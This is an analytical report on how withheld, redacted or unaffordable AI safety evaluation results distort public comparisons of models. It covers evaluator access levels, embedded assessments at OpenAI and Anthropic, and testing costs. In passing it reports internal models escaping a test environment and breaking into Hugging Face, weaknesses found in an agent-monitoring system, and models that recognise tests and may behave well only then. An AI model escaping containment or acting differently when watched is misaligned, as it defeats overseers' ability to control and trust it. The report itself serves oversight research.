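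In this case the public learned something about how the two versions differed. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a true figure above two plausible. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. The uncertainty mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. METR did agree that the risk of catastrophe was low.

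Redactions don't always hide much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that, apart from the cases it marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Earlier, METR (2026) had received a version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 that included five non-public passages. These cases are known because the companies gave METR access, so they are a poor sample of what companies keep private. Anthropic appears so often here partly because it has given outsiders access.

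Anthropic has also published things that made it look bad. Its August report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web gave the number of affected chats in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The blogger thezvi noted other admissions in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. These disclosures suggest that Anthropic does not try to hide every bad result, though it may still have withheld others.

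### Which reasons depend on the score

A result is missing not at random (MNAR) if the developer would have published it had it come out differently, and missing at random (MAR) if the developer would have withheld it either way. Each of the common reasons for leaving out a result can produce either kind of gap, depending on how the developer applies it.

| Reason | The gap is MAR if | The gap is MNAR if |
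|---|---|---|
| Dangerous detail | the developer withholds this kind of result for every model | it withholds only results that reveal a real danger |
| No valid test | nobody has a working test for such models | the developer rejects a test after seeing a bad score |
| Release deadline | staff run out of time | a bad score causes the delay |
| Confidentiality | an earlier agreement covers all results | the developer decides after reading the result |
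| Reputation | the developer avoids a topic whatever the result might be | it hides embarrassing results |
| Legal risk | lawyers rule out a type of test for every model in advance | they block results that could help someone sue |
| Competition | the developer keeps its methods secret however well they work | it hides scores that are worse than a rival's |

Deadlines, confidentiality and the lack of a valid test usually cause results to be missing at random (MAR). Reputation, legal risk and competition usually cause results to be missing not at random (MNAR), because bad results are more likely than good ones to embarrass a company or help someone sue it.

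The most respectable reason for withholding a result is that it contains dangerous detail, but whether this reason applies often depends on the score. If a model gives useless answers about making a pathogen, publishing them harms nobody, but if its answers are good, the developer has a real reason to keep them secret. Readers who treat every result withheld for this reason as harmless will therefore underestimate the most dangerous models. A developer can avoid much of this problem by publishing the score and withholding the questions and answers.

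The lack of a valid test is a serious problem for research on whether people could lose control of AI. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. A company may therefore have good scientific reasons to leave out such a score. The omission is more suspicious if the company published results from the same test for its previous model and doesn't explain what changed.

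Outside evaluators also leave out details. Cotra, who works with METR, notes that METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. She attributes such gaps to limited staff time and the need to protect intellectual property. Neither reason depends on whether the findings favored the developer, so these gaps are probably missing at random (MAR).

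Competition can lead a company to hide a poor score so that customers don't choose a rival, or to hide a successful method so that rivals can't copy it. Anthropic gave the second reason for redacting METR's evidence. If the methods that speed up research most are also the ones a company most wants to protect, the public evidence will tend to understate how fast its research is going. A redaction that protects a commercial advantage can also stop a rival from copying a useful safeguard. Cotra points out that companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is difficult both socially and legally.

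A developer's stated reason is weak evidence of its actual reason. Google promised a report without explaining the delay, and Anthropic cited misuse and commercial sensitivity. Neither cited reputation or legal risk, but a company worried about either would have little reason to admit it. The evidence on reputation comes mostly from unnamed employees, such as those Reuel and colleagues interviewed. Legal risk is even harder to document because lawyers' advice to a company is normally confidential.

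## What happens when outside evaluators are refused access?

Developers also affect the public record by choosing what outsiders can test. They may refuse access outright, or they may give an evaluator one version of the model, a few days and some of the documentation. The evaluator then has to skip any question that needs more, and readers of the finished report may not realise how much it leaves out.

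### What each level of access can answer

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: how much of the model evaluators can reach, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers all the internals and lets evaluators train the model further. The paper also lists an ordinary account at one end of this range and work inside the company at the other.

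| Access | What evaluators get | A question they can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | the released product, safeguards on | Can a customer get dangerous help from it? |
| Black-box, before release | prompts and answers, sometimes with safeguards off | What could it do for someone who got past the safeguards? |
| Grey-box | some internal numbers as well | Is a low score real, or partly chance? |
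| White-box | all internals, and further training | Does it have abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out? |
| Embedded | staff, records and live systems | Would the company notice if its own AI agents misbehaved? |

An evaluator with an ordinary account has to work around safeguards and prompt limits, and the limits can leave too few answers for a reliable score. The model is also already on the market, so a bad result comes too late to affect the release. Black-box access before release solves this timing problem. If the developer also supplies a version that doesn't refuse, evaluators can estimate the worst case. If they can read the model's written reasoning, they have a better chance of telling whether it couldn't do a task or wouldn't do it.

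Deeper access mostly makes a reassuring result more believable. Suppose a model picks the wrong answer to a question about pathogens. An evaluator with black-box access would record a failure, but one with grey-box access might see that the model gave the right answer a probability of 49%, which suggests it has some relevant knowledge.

Evaluators also need information and time. Those who have seen the developer's results can look for what the developer missed instead of repeating its tests. Charnock and colleagues found that the time allowed ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may be enough to run an existing test, but it leaves little time to design a new one or work out why a result looks odd.

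Poor access can produce false alarms, but the greater worry is that evaluators will miss a real danger. Finding nothing is therefore weaker evidence of safety after three days of black-box testing than after a month with access to the model's internals, yet the two results look the same in a comparison table.

Developers have reasons to refuse access. An outsider can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and a malicious one could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry secrets from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods that other industries use for auditors, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. They suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access when the release decision depends on the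 result.

Some safety questions go beyond the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release, and that the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. An embedded assessment is meant to cover these questions by having evaluators work inside the company, with roughly the access an employee has to its systems, staff and documents.

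METR ran the first embedded assessment in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Someone with only an ordinary account probably could not have found them.

That summer, METR and the group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's internal models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Although they were working on site, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

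### The UK institute in September 2026

The UK AI Security Institute has typically tested models before release, but it depends on companies' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary.

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 9 September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. People in Britain feared that Washington would become the only reviewer of the most advanced models.

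On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request, saying that both companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company had answered a request for confirmation by 25 September, when Kelly (2026) summarised the story in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

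Kelly counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Politico, however, reported that the company was being asked to wait, which is different from refusing. It is unclear whether the institute received the models after the American tests ended. The institute could presumably use the released versions like any other customer, but it had lost access before the launch and, unless Anthropic and OpenAI supplied them later, access to versions without safeguards.

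The official's explanation affects what readers can infer from the missing results. Suppose ten new American models are due for testing and three would fail. If the White House holds back all ten, readers have no reason to suspect any one model more than the others. The results are missing at random (MAR), because whether a result is missing depends only on where the developer is based and how new the model is. If developers instead hold back the three that would fail and one that would pass, a held-back model has a three-in-four chance of failing, and the results are missing not at random (MNAR).

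A blanket rule still does damage. If the British institute has no early results on any American model, nobody can use its tests to compare American models with models from elsewhere. The rule can also become selective in practice. The White House reportedly asked the companies to wait until American testing was done. If officials then let the British see only the models that had done well, whether a British result was missing would depend on how the model did in the American tests. To check for this, an outsider would need a list of all the models covered and the date the institute got each one.

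Anthropic's reason for not submitting the earlier model is unclear, so that gap could be of either kind. The order of events fits two explanations equally well: Anthropic was hiding a bad result and the government request gave it cover, or the company was already following American policy on 9 September.

### Four groups inside OpenAI

Meanwhile, the two companies were promising private evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published at the end of that month, welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

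On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary pledges by AI companies. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found that claim plausible but said the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

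Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessor groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

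The terms varied a good deal:

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | six people for four months; selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
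| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second test of its monitoring planned | samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | limits unclear |
| Transluce | how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
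| Goodfire | what happens inside models during training | researchers on site, using Goodfire's own tools | findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, some to the public; limits unclear |

OpenAI has agreed to open one reinforcement learning run to METR. In this kind of training, a model tries things and gets rewarded for success. METR may choose what to look for within that run, but it can't switch to a different one if the run turns out to be unremarkable.

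Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work, but he also relayed a report that Goodfire had turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

### "One part of one model's training"

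Apollo Research had the most ambitious assignment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke models into trying it, whether models have tried it during OpenAI's internal use, and whether their written reasoning would reveal an attempt. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and to researchers who could explain them.

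Less than three weeks later, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions during the talks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 5 December that the talks were continuing.

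Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale wrote in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, and not enough to assess the claims in Apollo's assignment.

Chen used the word "initial," so OpenAI may have planned wider access later. But the list OpenAI published for the first stage already included several models and its monitoring systems. If Meinke has the scope right, OpenAI was offering less than it had announced even for that stage. Chen's account would mean that Meinke mistook a starting point for the whole offer. Outsiders can't tell from the two sides' statements which account is correct.

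What Apollo could conclude depends heavily on the scope of its access. A close look at part of one model's training might show whether that training rewarded subversion. It would provide little evidence about how the model behaves in tests or inside OpenAI, and none about other models. Apollo plans to list in its reports the questions it could not assess, so readers should at least be able to see the gaps if the scope stays narrow.

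### Who can limit what evaluators publish

Evaluators may be given access to information without being free to publish it. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic and colleagues' review of the August risk report. They began the review before the company announced wider access for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has no such veto. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI could ask to remove very little or a great deal. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's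 board. The committee also receives the complete report.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

The restriction on internal-only models may matter more than the redactions. Transluce will have access to at least one of these models but can't publish any results about it, whether good or bad. A company might keep a model internal because it did badly on safety tests, in which case the rule would hide the worst results. Those results would be missing not at random (MNAR), even if OpenAI redacted nothing from the report.

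OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this is one of seven principles for outside assessors that the company released in September. There is a good case for it, since a description of an unfixed security hole helps attackers. But bad results may then reach the public later than good ones, and someone who compares two models during the delay might see only the good results for both.

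Charnock and colleagues propose that developers should have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and that evaluators should state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Developers would also have to give a specific reason whenever they deny a request for information. Apollo's published terms come close to the proposal on redaction. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions, but OpenAI can remove the evidence behind them, in which case readers would have to take the conclusions on trust.

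### Talking to the staff

Employees can tell an evaluator things that nobody thought to put in a document. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom the company has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

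Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep an unwelcome, undocumented fact out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined.

Employees also have to feel able to talk. On 9 October, about five weeks before the pilot began, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or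 speaking out.

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public doesn't have the evidence to decide between these accounts. Even if OpenAI had a sound reason for the dismissals, other employees may have concluded that talking to evaluators could hurt their careers. If so, evaluators will hear less from them, and neither the evaluators nor their readers will know what is missing.

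### Gaps that start with the evaluator

Sometimes the developer grants access but the evaluator declines to give a verdict. Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to provide a formal assessment, for reasons given in Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (2026). Apollo's preliminary tests had found no glaring misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. A model that knows it is being tested may behave well only for the test. Apollo judged that it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop.

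This was a responsible decision, but readers could easily misread the missing result. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (covertly working against its developer) than the models it was compared with. Apollo's decision doesn't support a claim that Opus 4.6 is dangerous or that it is safe, so having a result for Sol and none for Opus 4.6 doesn't show that Sol is the safer model.

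Missing results may also become more common for the models that people most want to know about. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, evaluators will more often have to choose between a result they don't trust and no result. Apollo gives models' awareness of being tested as one reason it wants to look at training and internal use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

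Governments can also leave gaps by testing a model and keeping the result to themselves. They may have good reasons, since a detailed finding about weapons could help someone build one. The September events show how American officials might test a model first and publish nothing while British officials wait for access. The public record would then look the same as if no government had tested the model. Ruberry noted growing concern about how little the Trump administration had revealed of its AI security framework, so outsiders may not even know what the American tests cover.

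Evaluators avoid some of these problems by testing only products that anyone can buy. The US Government Accountability Office tested four chatbots without asking the companies, so it decided for itself what to cover.

### What companies do with the findings

When an evaluator gets access, finds a serious problem and publishes it, readers still need to know whether the company fixed it, because the result may no longer apply to the model on sale. For the Belfer Center study *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of such fixes. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and counted 1,120 separate findings in them.

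Most findings were not alarming, but the researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case.

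The 86% may include problems that companies fixed, because the study counted a response only when a company published a specific change, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly credited it to the finding. A developer that fixed the flaw in its next model without announcing it would count as not having responded. So would one that described the fix in a system card without mentioning who had found the problem. The study can't distinguish these companies from those that did nothing, just as a count of empty cells can't distinguish withheld results from tests that nobody ran.

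The sample includes only published findings, so it may miss problems that an evaluator reported privately and the company fixed before release. Companies may well respond better to private reports, since they can act without admitting anything, but they may also respond worse, since nobody is watching. Casper, who also worked on both of the papers about access by Charnock and colleagues, has long argued for stronger outside scrutiny. The study recommends formal rules for access, response and follow-up like those in the food, drug and finance industries. Readers can reject that recommendation and still accept the main result, which is that for most of the serious problems outsiders have published, a customer can't tell from the company's public statements whether the problem is still there.

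## How does cost decide which models are tested?

Evaluators with full access to a model still have to pay for the tests. A single automated run can cost tens of dollars and a laboratory trial nearly $2 million, so most evaluators have to choose which models to test and how thoroughly.

### The price of a test run

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI agents on standard tasks, reported spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. An agent takes many steps to finish a task, and the evaluator pays for all the text it reads and writes. These benchmarks measure capability in areas such as coding and customer service, but safety tests of agents cost money for the same reason.

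*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that running a typical agent through seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks cost about $800, but costs varied widely. One task on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, cost 8 cents with DeepSeek R1 and $32 with Claude Opus 4.1. The difference comes from the model's price and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and controls how often the model is called.

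The leaderboard ran each combination only once. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. Repeats matter for safety because an agent that leaks private data one time in eight will leak nothing in most single runs.

Academic safety tests tend to be smaller. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, cost its developers $7,973.81, nearly all of it in fees to model providers. A run of 50 samples on one coding task, with a second model as monitor, cost $40.76. *Risky-Bench* (2026) tested seven mostly low-priced models on about 1,000 tasks each for an estimated $1,500, although the prices and token counts it lists give a total closer to $2,400. Tests of long, difficult work cost more. The Decoder reports that METR gave each of six models a $10,000 budget to try to speed up the training of a small language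 model.

### Paying for people

Companies rarely publish what they pay for expert red-teaming. Toloka, which sells such services, says the cost rises in line with the testers' time. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for human work in its speed-up test, ten experts working full-time for two weeks would cost $120,000. Automated attacks are much cheaper. *AI Security Testing Costs Overview*, by the consultancy Netguru, puts one full automated run at over $1,200, a cost that recurs for every model.

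Uplift trials are the most expensive because they need many participants as well as expert staff. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus, using either language models or only the internet. The trial took 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety laboratory. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers says it cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and occupied a team of four for more than a year.

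The post argues that skilled staff are scarcer than money, and notes that two biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build. This comparison slightly favors trials, because anyone can run a finished benchmark on the next model for a small fee. The post responds that models now become too capable for most benchmarks within months. But trials also date quickly, and four new frontier models came out while this trial was running.

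The post also says that adding another model is easy once the participants are in place. That helps researchers test whether AI in general makes novices more capable, but to find out which model helps most, they would need a separate group for each. Splitting this trial's AI group among four models would have left about 19 people per model, and even the full trial found no significant effect on success across its three core tasks. Trials like this will therefore rarely supply a missing result for one particular model.

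A cheaper study design leaves out laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written questions and coding tasks. Such tests can show whether a model helps people find the right answer, but not whether they could carry out the procedure in a laboratory.

Governments have more money, but their budgets are also limited. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* describes six contracts to help assess serious AI risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The contracts average €1.5 million each, roughly the price of one laboratory trial, and that money must also pay for modelling the risks and building the tests.

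### What a small budget buys

A small budget limited which models *CAREFUL-Bench* (November 2026) tested. The benchmark checks whether models that call software tools also take actions the task didn't require. It had $100 for models available only through a paid service. That covered Claude Haiku 5.5 under every condition and the more expensive Claude Sonnet 5.5 under some of them, with nothing left for any other developer's paid models.

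A small open model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, beat Sonnet 5.5 on ordinary accuracy, 70.1 to 64.9, but Sonnet 5.5 led 59.1 to 53.6 once unwanted actions counted as failures. Readers would not have seen this reversal if the budget had been slightly smaller.

Evaluators can also save money by stopping a model early. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, capped the cost of each attempt and counted an attempt that hit the cap as a failure. Most successful models finished well below the cap, so it probably didn't distort the results much. A tighter cap would make a slow but capable hacking agent look harmless.

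Many evaluators try to avoid this by spending until the score stops rising. METR (2026) pointed out in a July note that this score isn't well defined if a model keeps improving as the evaluator spends more. In that case, a well-funded evaluator and a poorly funded one can both test the same model properly and publish different results.

Testing in only one language also costs less. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most testing is limited to English. Adding a second language roughly doubles the number of prompts and requires people who can judge the answers, so there may be public results on a model's safeguards in English but none in Swahili.

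Small budgets also strengthen the preference for popular models. A team that can afford to test only three models tends to pick ones that its readers use and earlier papers have tested. Each new result then makes those models more convenient for the next team to test.

### How far academic papers trail the best models

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how old or weak the models tested in academic papers are. Its search of a research database found 112,303 candidate papers, of which 18,574 tested a named language model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education.

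They scored models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. They calculated each paper's gap by subtracting the score of the highest-scoring model it tested from the score of the best model publicly available at the time.

The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was widening by 4.07 points a year. The most commonly tested model was GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, GPT-4 in 2024, and GPT-4o in both 2025 and early 2026.

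The size of the gap depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text disclosed this, and for the others Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, while assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 usable papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. The models tested in a typical paper therefore trail the best models, but perhaps by much less than the headline figure.

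Gringras and Salahshoor registered their hypotheses and methods publicly before posting the paper. This makes changes of plan visible, though it doesn't rule out that they had already seen some of the data. They expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to use weaker models than papers with positive ones, and reported finding no clear difference. They also disclosed switching from the model they had planned to use for reading the papers to a DeepSeek model, partly because it cost about 7% as much.

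The audit covers capability tests, so it doesn't show how far safety tests lag. It also doesn't show that cost causes the gap, since slow publication would also produce one. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to repeat the analysis against the best reasonably priced model available at the time, which would have helped to separate the effect of cost from that of slow publication, but they lacked historical prices. They still recommend that funders pay for access to the models, which is sensible if cost is a large part of the problem.

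### When price is a harmless reason

If whether a result is missing depends only on the model's known price, the results are missing at random (MAR), and an analyst can adjust for the gaps. Suppose there are 20 cheap models and 20 expensive ones, and an evaluator can afford to test 16 cheap and 4 expensive. Four of the 16 cheap models tested (25%) and two of the 4 expensive ones (50%) give dangerous help. The overall rate among tested models is 6 out of 20, or 30%. But half of all 40 models are expensive, so the analyst should weight the two groups equally, which raises the estimate to 37.5%.

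That figure is very uncertain because the evaluator tested only four expensive models. If the evaluator had tested none, the analyst would have to guess from the cheap models how expensive ones behave.

The adjustment also fails if the evaluator's choice among the expensive models depended on something the analyst can't see. Two models can have the same price per word, but if one writes five times as much before answering, it costs five times as much to test, and the extra reasoning may also make it more capable. Suppose the evaluator picked the four expensive models that wrote least, and 12 of the other 16 would have given dangerous help. If the cheap models' rate of 25% holds for all 20 of them, the true share is 19 out of 40, or 47.5%. The adjusted estimate of 37.5% is too low because the results are missing not at random (MNAR) for an analyst who knows only the listed prices.

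Publishing the full cost of each run would help, but the figures are often poor. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that inconsistent accounting distorted comparisons of agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and reconstructed the costs from 58,197 records. Toby Ord asked METR what its benchmark had cost to run for each model and learned that there was no easy answer.

A more expensive agent is not always more capable. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and got 40% right, while another built on GPT-5 cost $171 and got 42%, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. In this case, leaving out the more expensive agent would not have hidden a stronger one.

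### Letting chance choose the gaps

An evaluator who can't afford every test can decide at random which ones to skip. Statisticians call this planned missingness. A random draw doesn't depend on a model's price, fame or likely score, so the skipped results are missing completely at random (MCAR) by design.

Take six models and four tests, with enough money for 12 of the 24 cells. Four tests can form six different pairs, so the evaluator can shuffle the models and give each one a different pair:

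| | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | test | test | – | – |
| Model 2 | test | – | test | – |
| Model 3 | test | – | – | test |
| Model 4 | – | test | test | – |
| Model 5 | – | test | – | test |
| Model 6 | – | – | test | test |

In the random design, each of the six models gets two of the four tests and each test covers three models, which makes 12 model-test pairs. Suppose three of the models are cheap to test and fail 10% of the time on every test, while the other three are expensive and fail 30% of the time, so the true average is 20%. The random design gives exactly 20% because each model appears twice. An evaluator who used the 12 pairs to run all four tests on the cheap models would report 10%.

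Random selection is less reliable for any one test. Nine times out of ten, the three models that take the jailbreak test will include both cheap and expensive ones, and their average will be about 3 points too high or too low. One time in ten, all three will be cheap or all three will be expensive, and the average will be off by 10 points. An evaluator draws only once, so these errors don't cancel out as they would over many draws.

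Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, use a similar idea within a single benchmark. They run each new model on a random sample of the prompts, which keeps the estimate of its average score unbiased, and predict the skipped scores to narrow the margin of error. Ndzomga found that rankings based on random subsets of agent tasks varied a lot from one draw to the next. Choosing tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved gave more stable rankings, but such a selection is less informative about a model's absolute score.

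Choosing the gaps at random can also be expensive. If a test costs $100 on a cheap model and $900 on an expensive one, running all four tests on the three cheap models costs $1,200. The random design has the same number of cells but costs $6,000. An evaluator with less money could give the expensive cells a lower probability of selection and publish the probabilities. The gaps would then be missing at random (MAR), and an analyst could correct for them by giving more weight to the expensive results.

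The design also requires access to every model in the draw. If model 5's developer refuses the sabotage test, the missing result is no longer random, and substituting a model from a more willing developer would hide that. The evaluator should leave the cell blank and record the refusal. A smaller problem is that the draw can't include models released after it.

Random gaps are good for estimating how a group of models behaves on average, but even with full access they are less suited to questions about particular models. If exactly one model is dangerous on exactly one test, this design has a 50% chance of missing it, so a developer deciding whether to release that model needs the specific result. The design may also be poor for comparing two particular models. Of the 15 pairs of models in the table, 12 have one test in common and three have none.

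## When does a gap change which model looks safer?

Suppose two models have taken the same five tests, each of which measures how often a model gives a harmful response. A lower rate indicates a safer model.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 6% | 8% | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Model B | 8% | 9% | 10% | 11% | 12% | 10% |

B is safer on average, and its worst result is much better than A's. But A's developer publishes only the results of tests 1 to 3, while B's developer publishes all of its results. Readers see a mean of 6% for A and 10% for B, so A looks safer.

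Comparing the models only on the tests they share doesn't help here, because A still leads, with 6% to B's 9%. The shared tests are the ones A's developer chose to publish because A did well on them. Readers would see the same two figures if B's developer also withheld its two worst results. Withholding two results each helps A more, because A's results vary more.

The size of the distortion depends on how much is missing and how different it is from the rest:

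$$\text{full mean} - \text{published mean} = \text{share missing} \times (\text{mean of missing results} - \text{mean of published results})$$

For A this is 0.4 × (21 − 6), or 6 points, which is three times B's true lead of 2 points. A's developer could have made A look safer than B by withholding only the 22% result, which would have left A with a mean of 9.5% against B's 10%. Readers can't do this calculation without the missing results, but they can ask how bad those results would have to be to put B ahead.

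### Publishing only the results below a cut-off

A developer might withhold every result above some level that it finds embarrassing. Suppose a model's harmful-response rates over many tests follow a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the developer publishes only the rates below a cut-off $c$. The mean of the published rates is then

$$\mu - \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{\Phi(a)}, \qquad a = \frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

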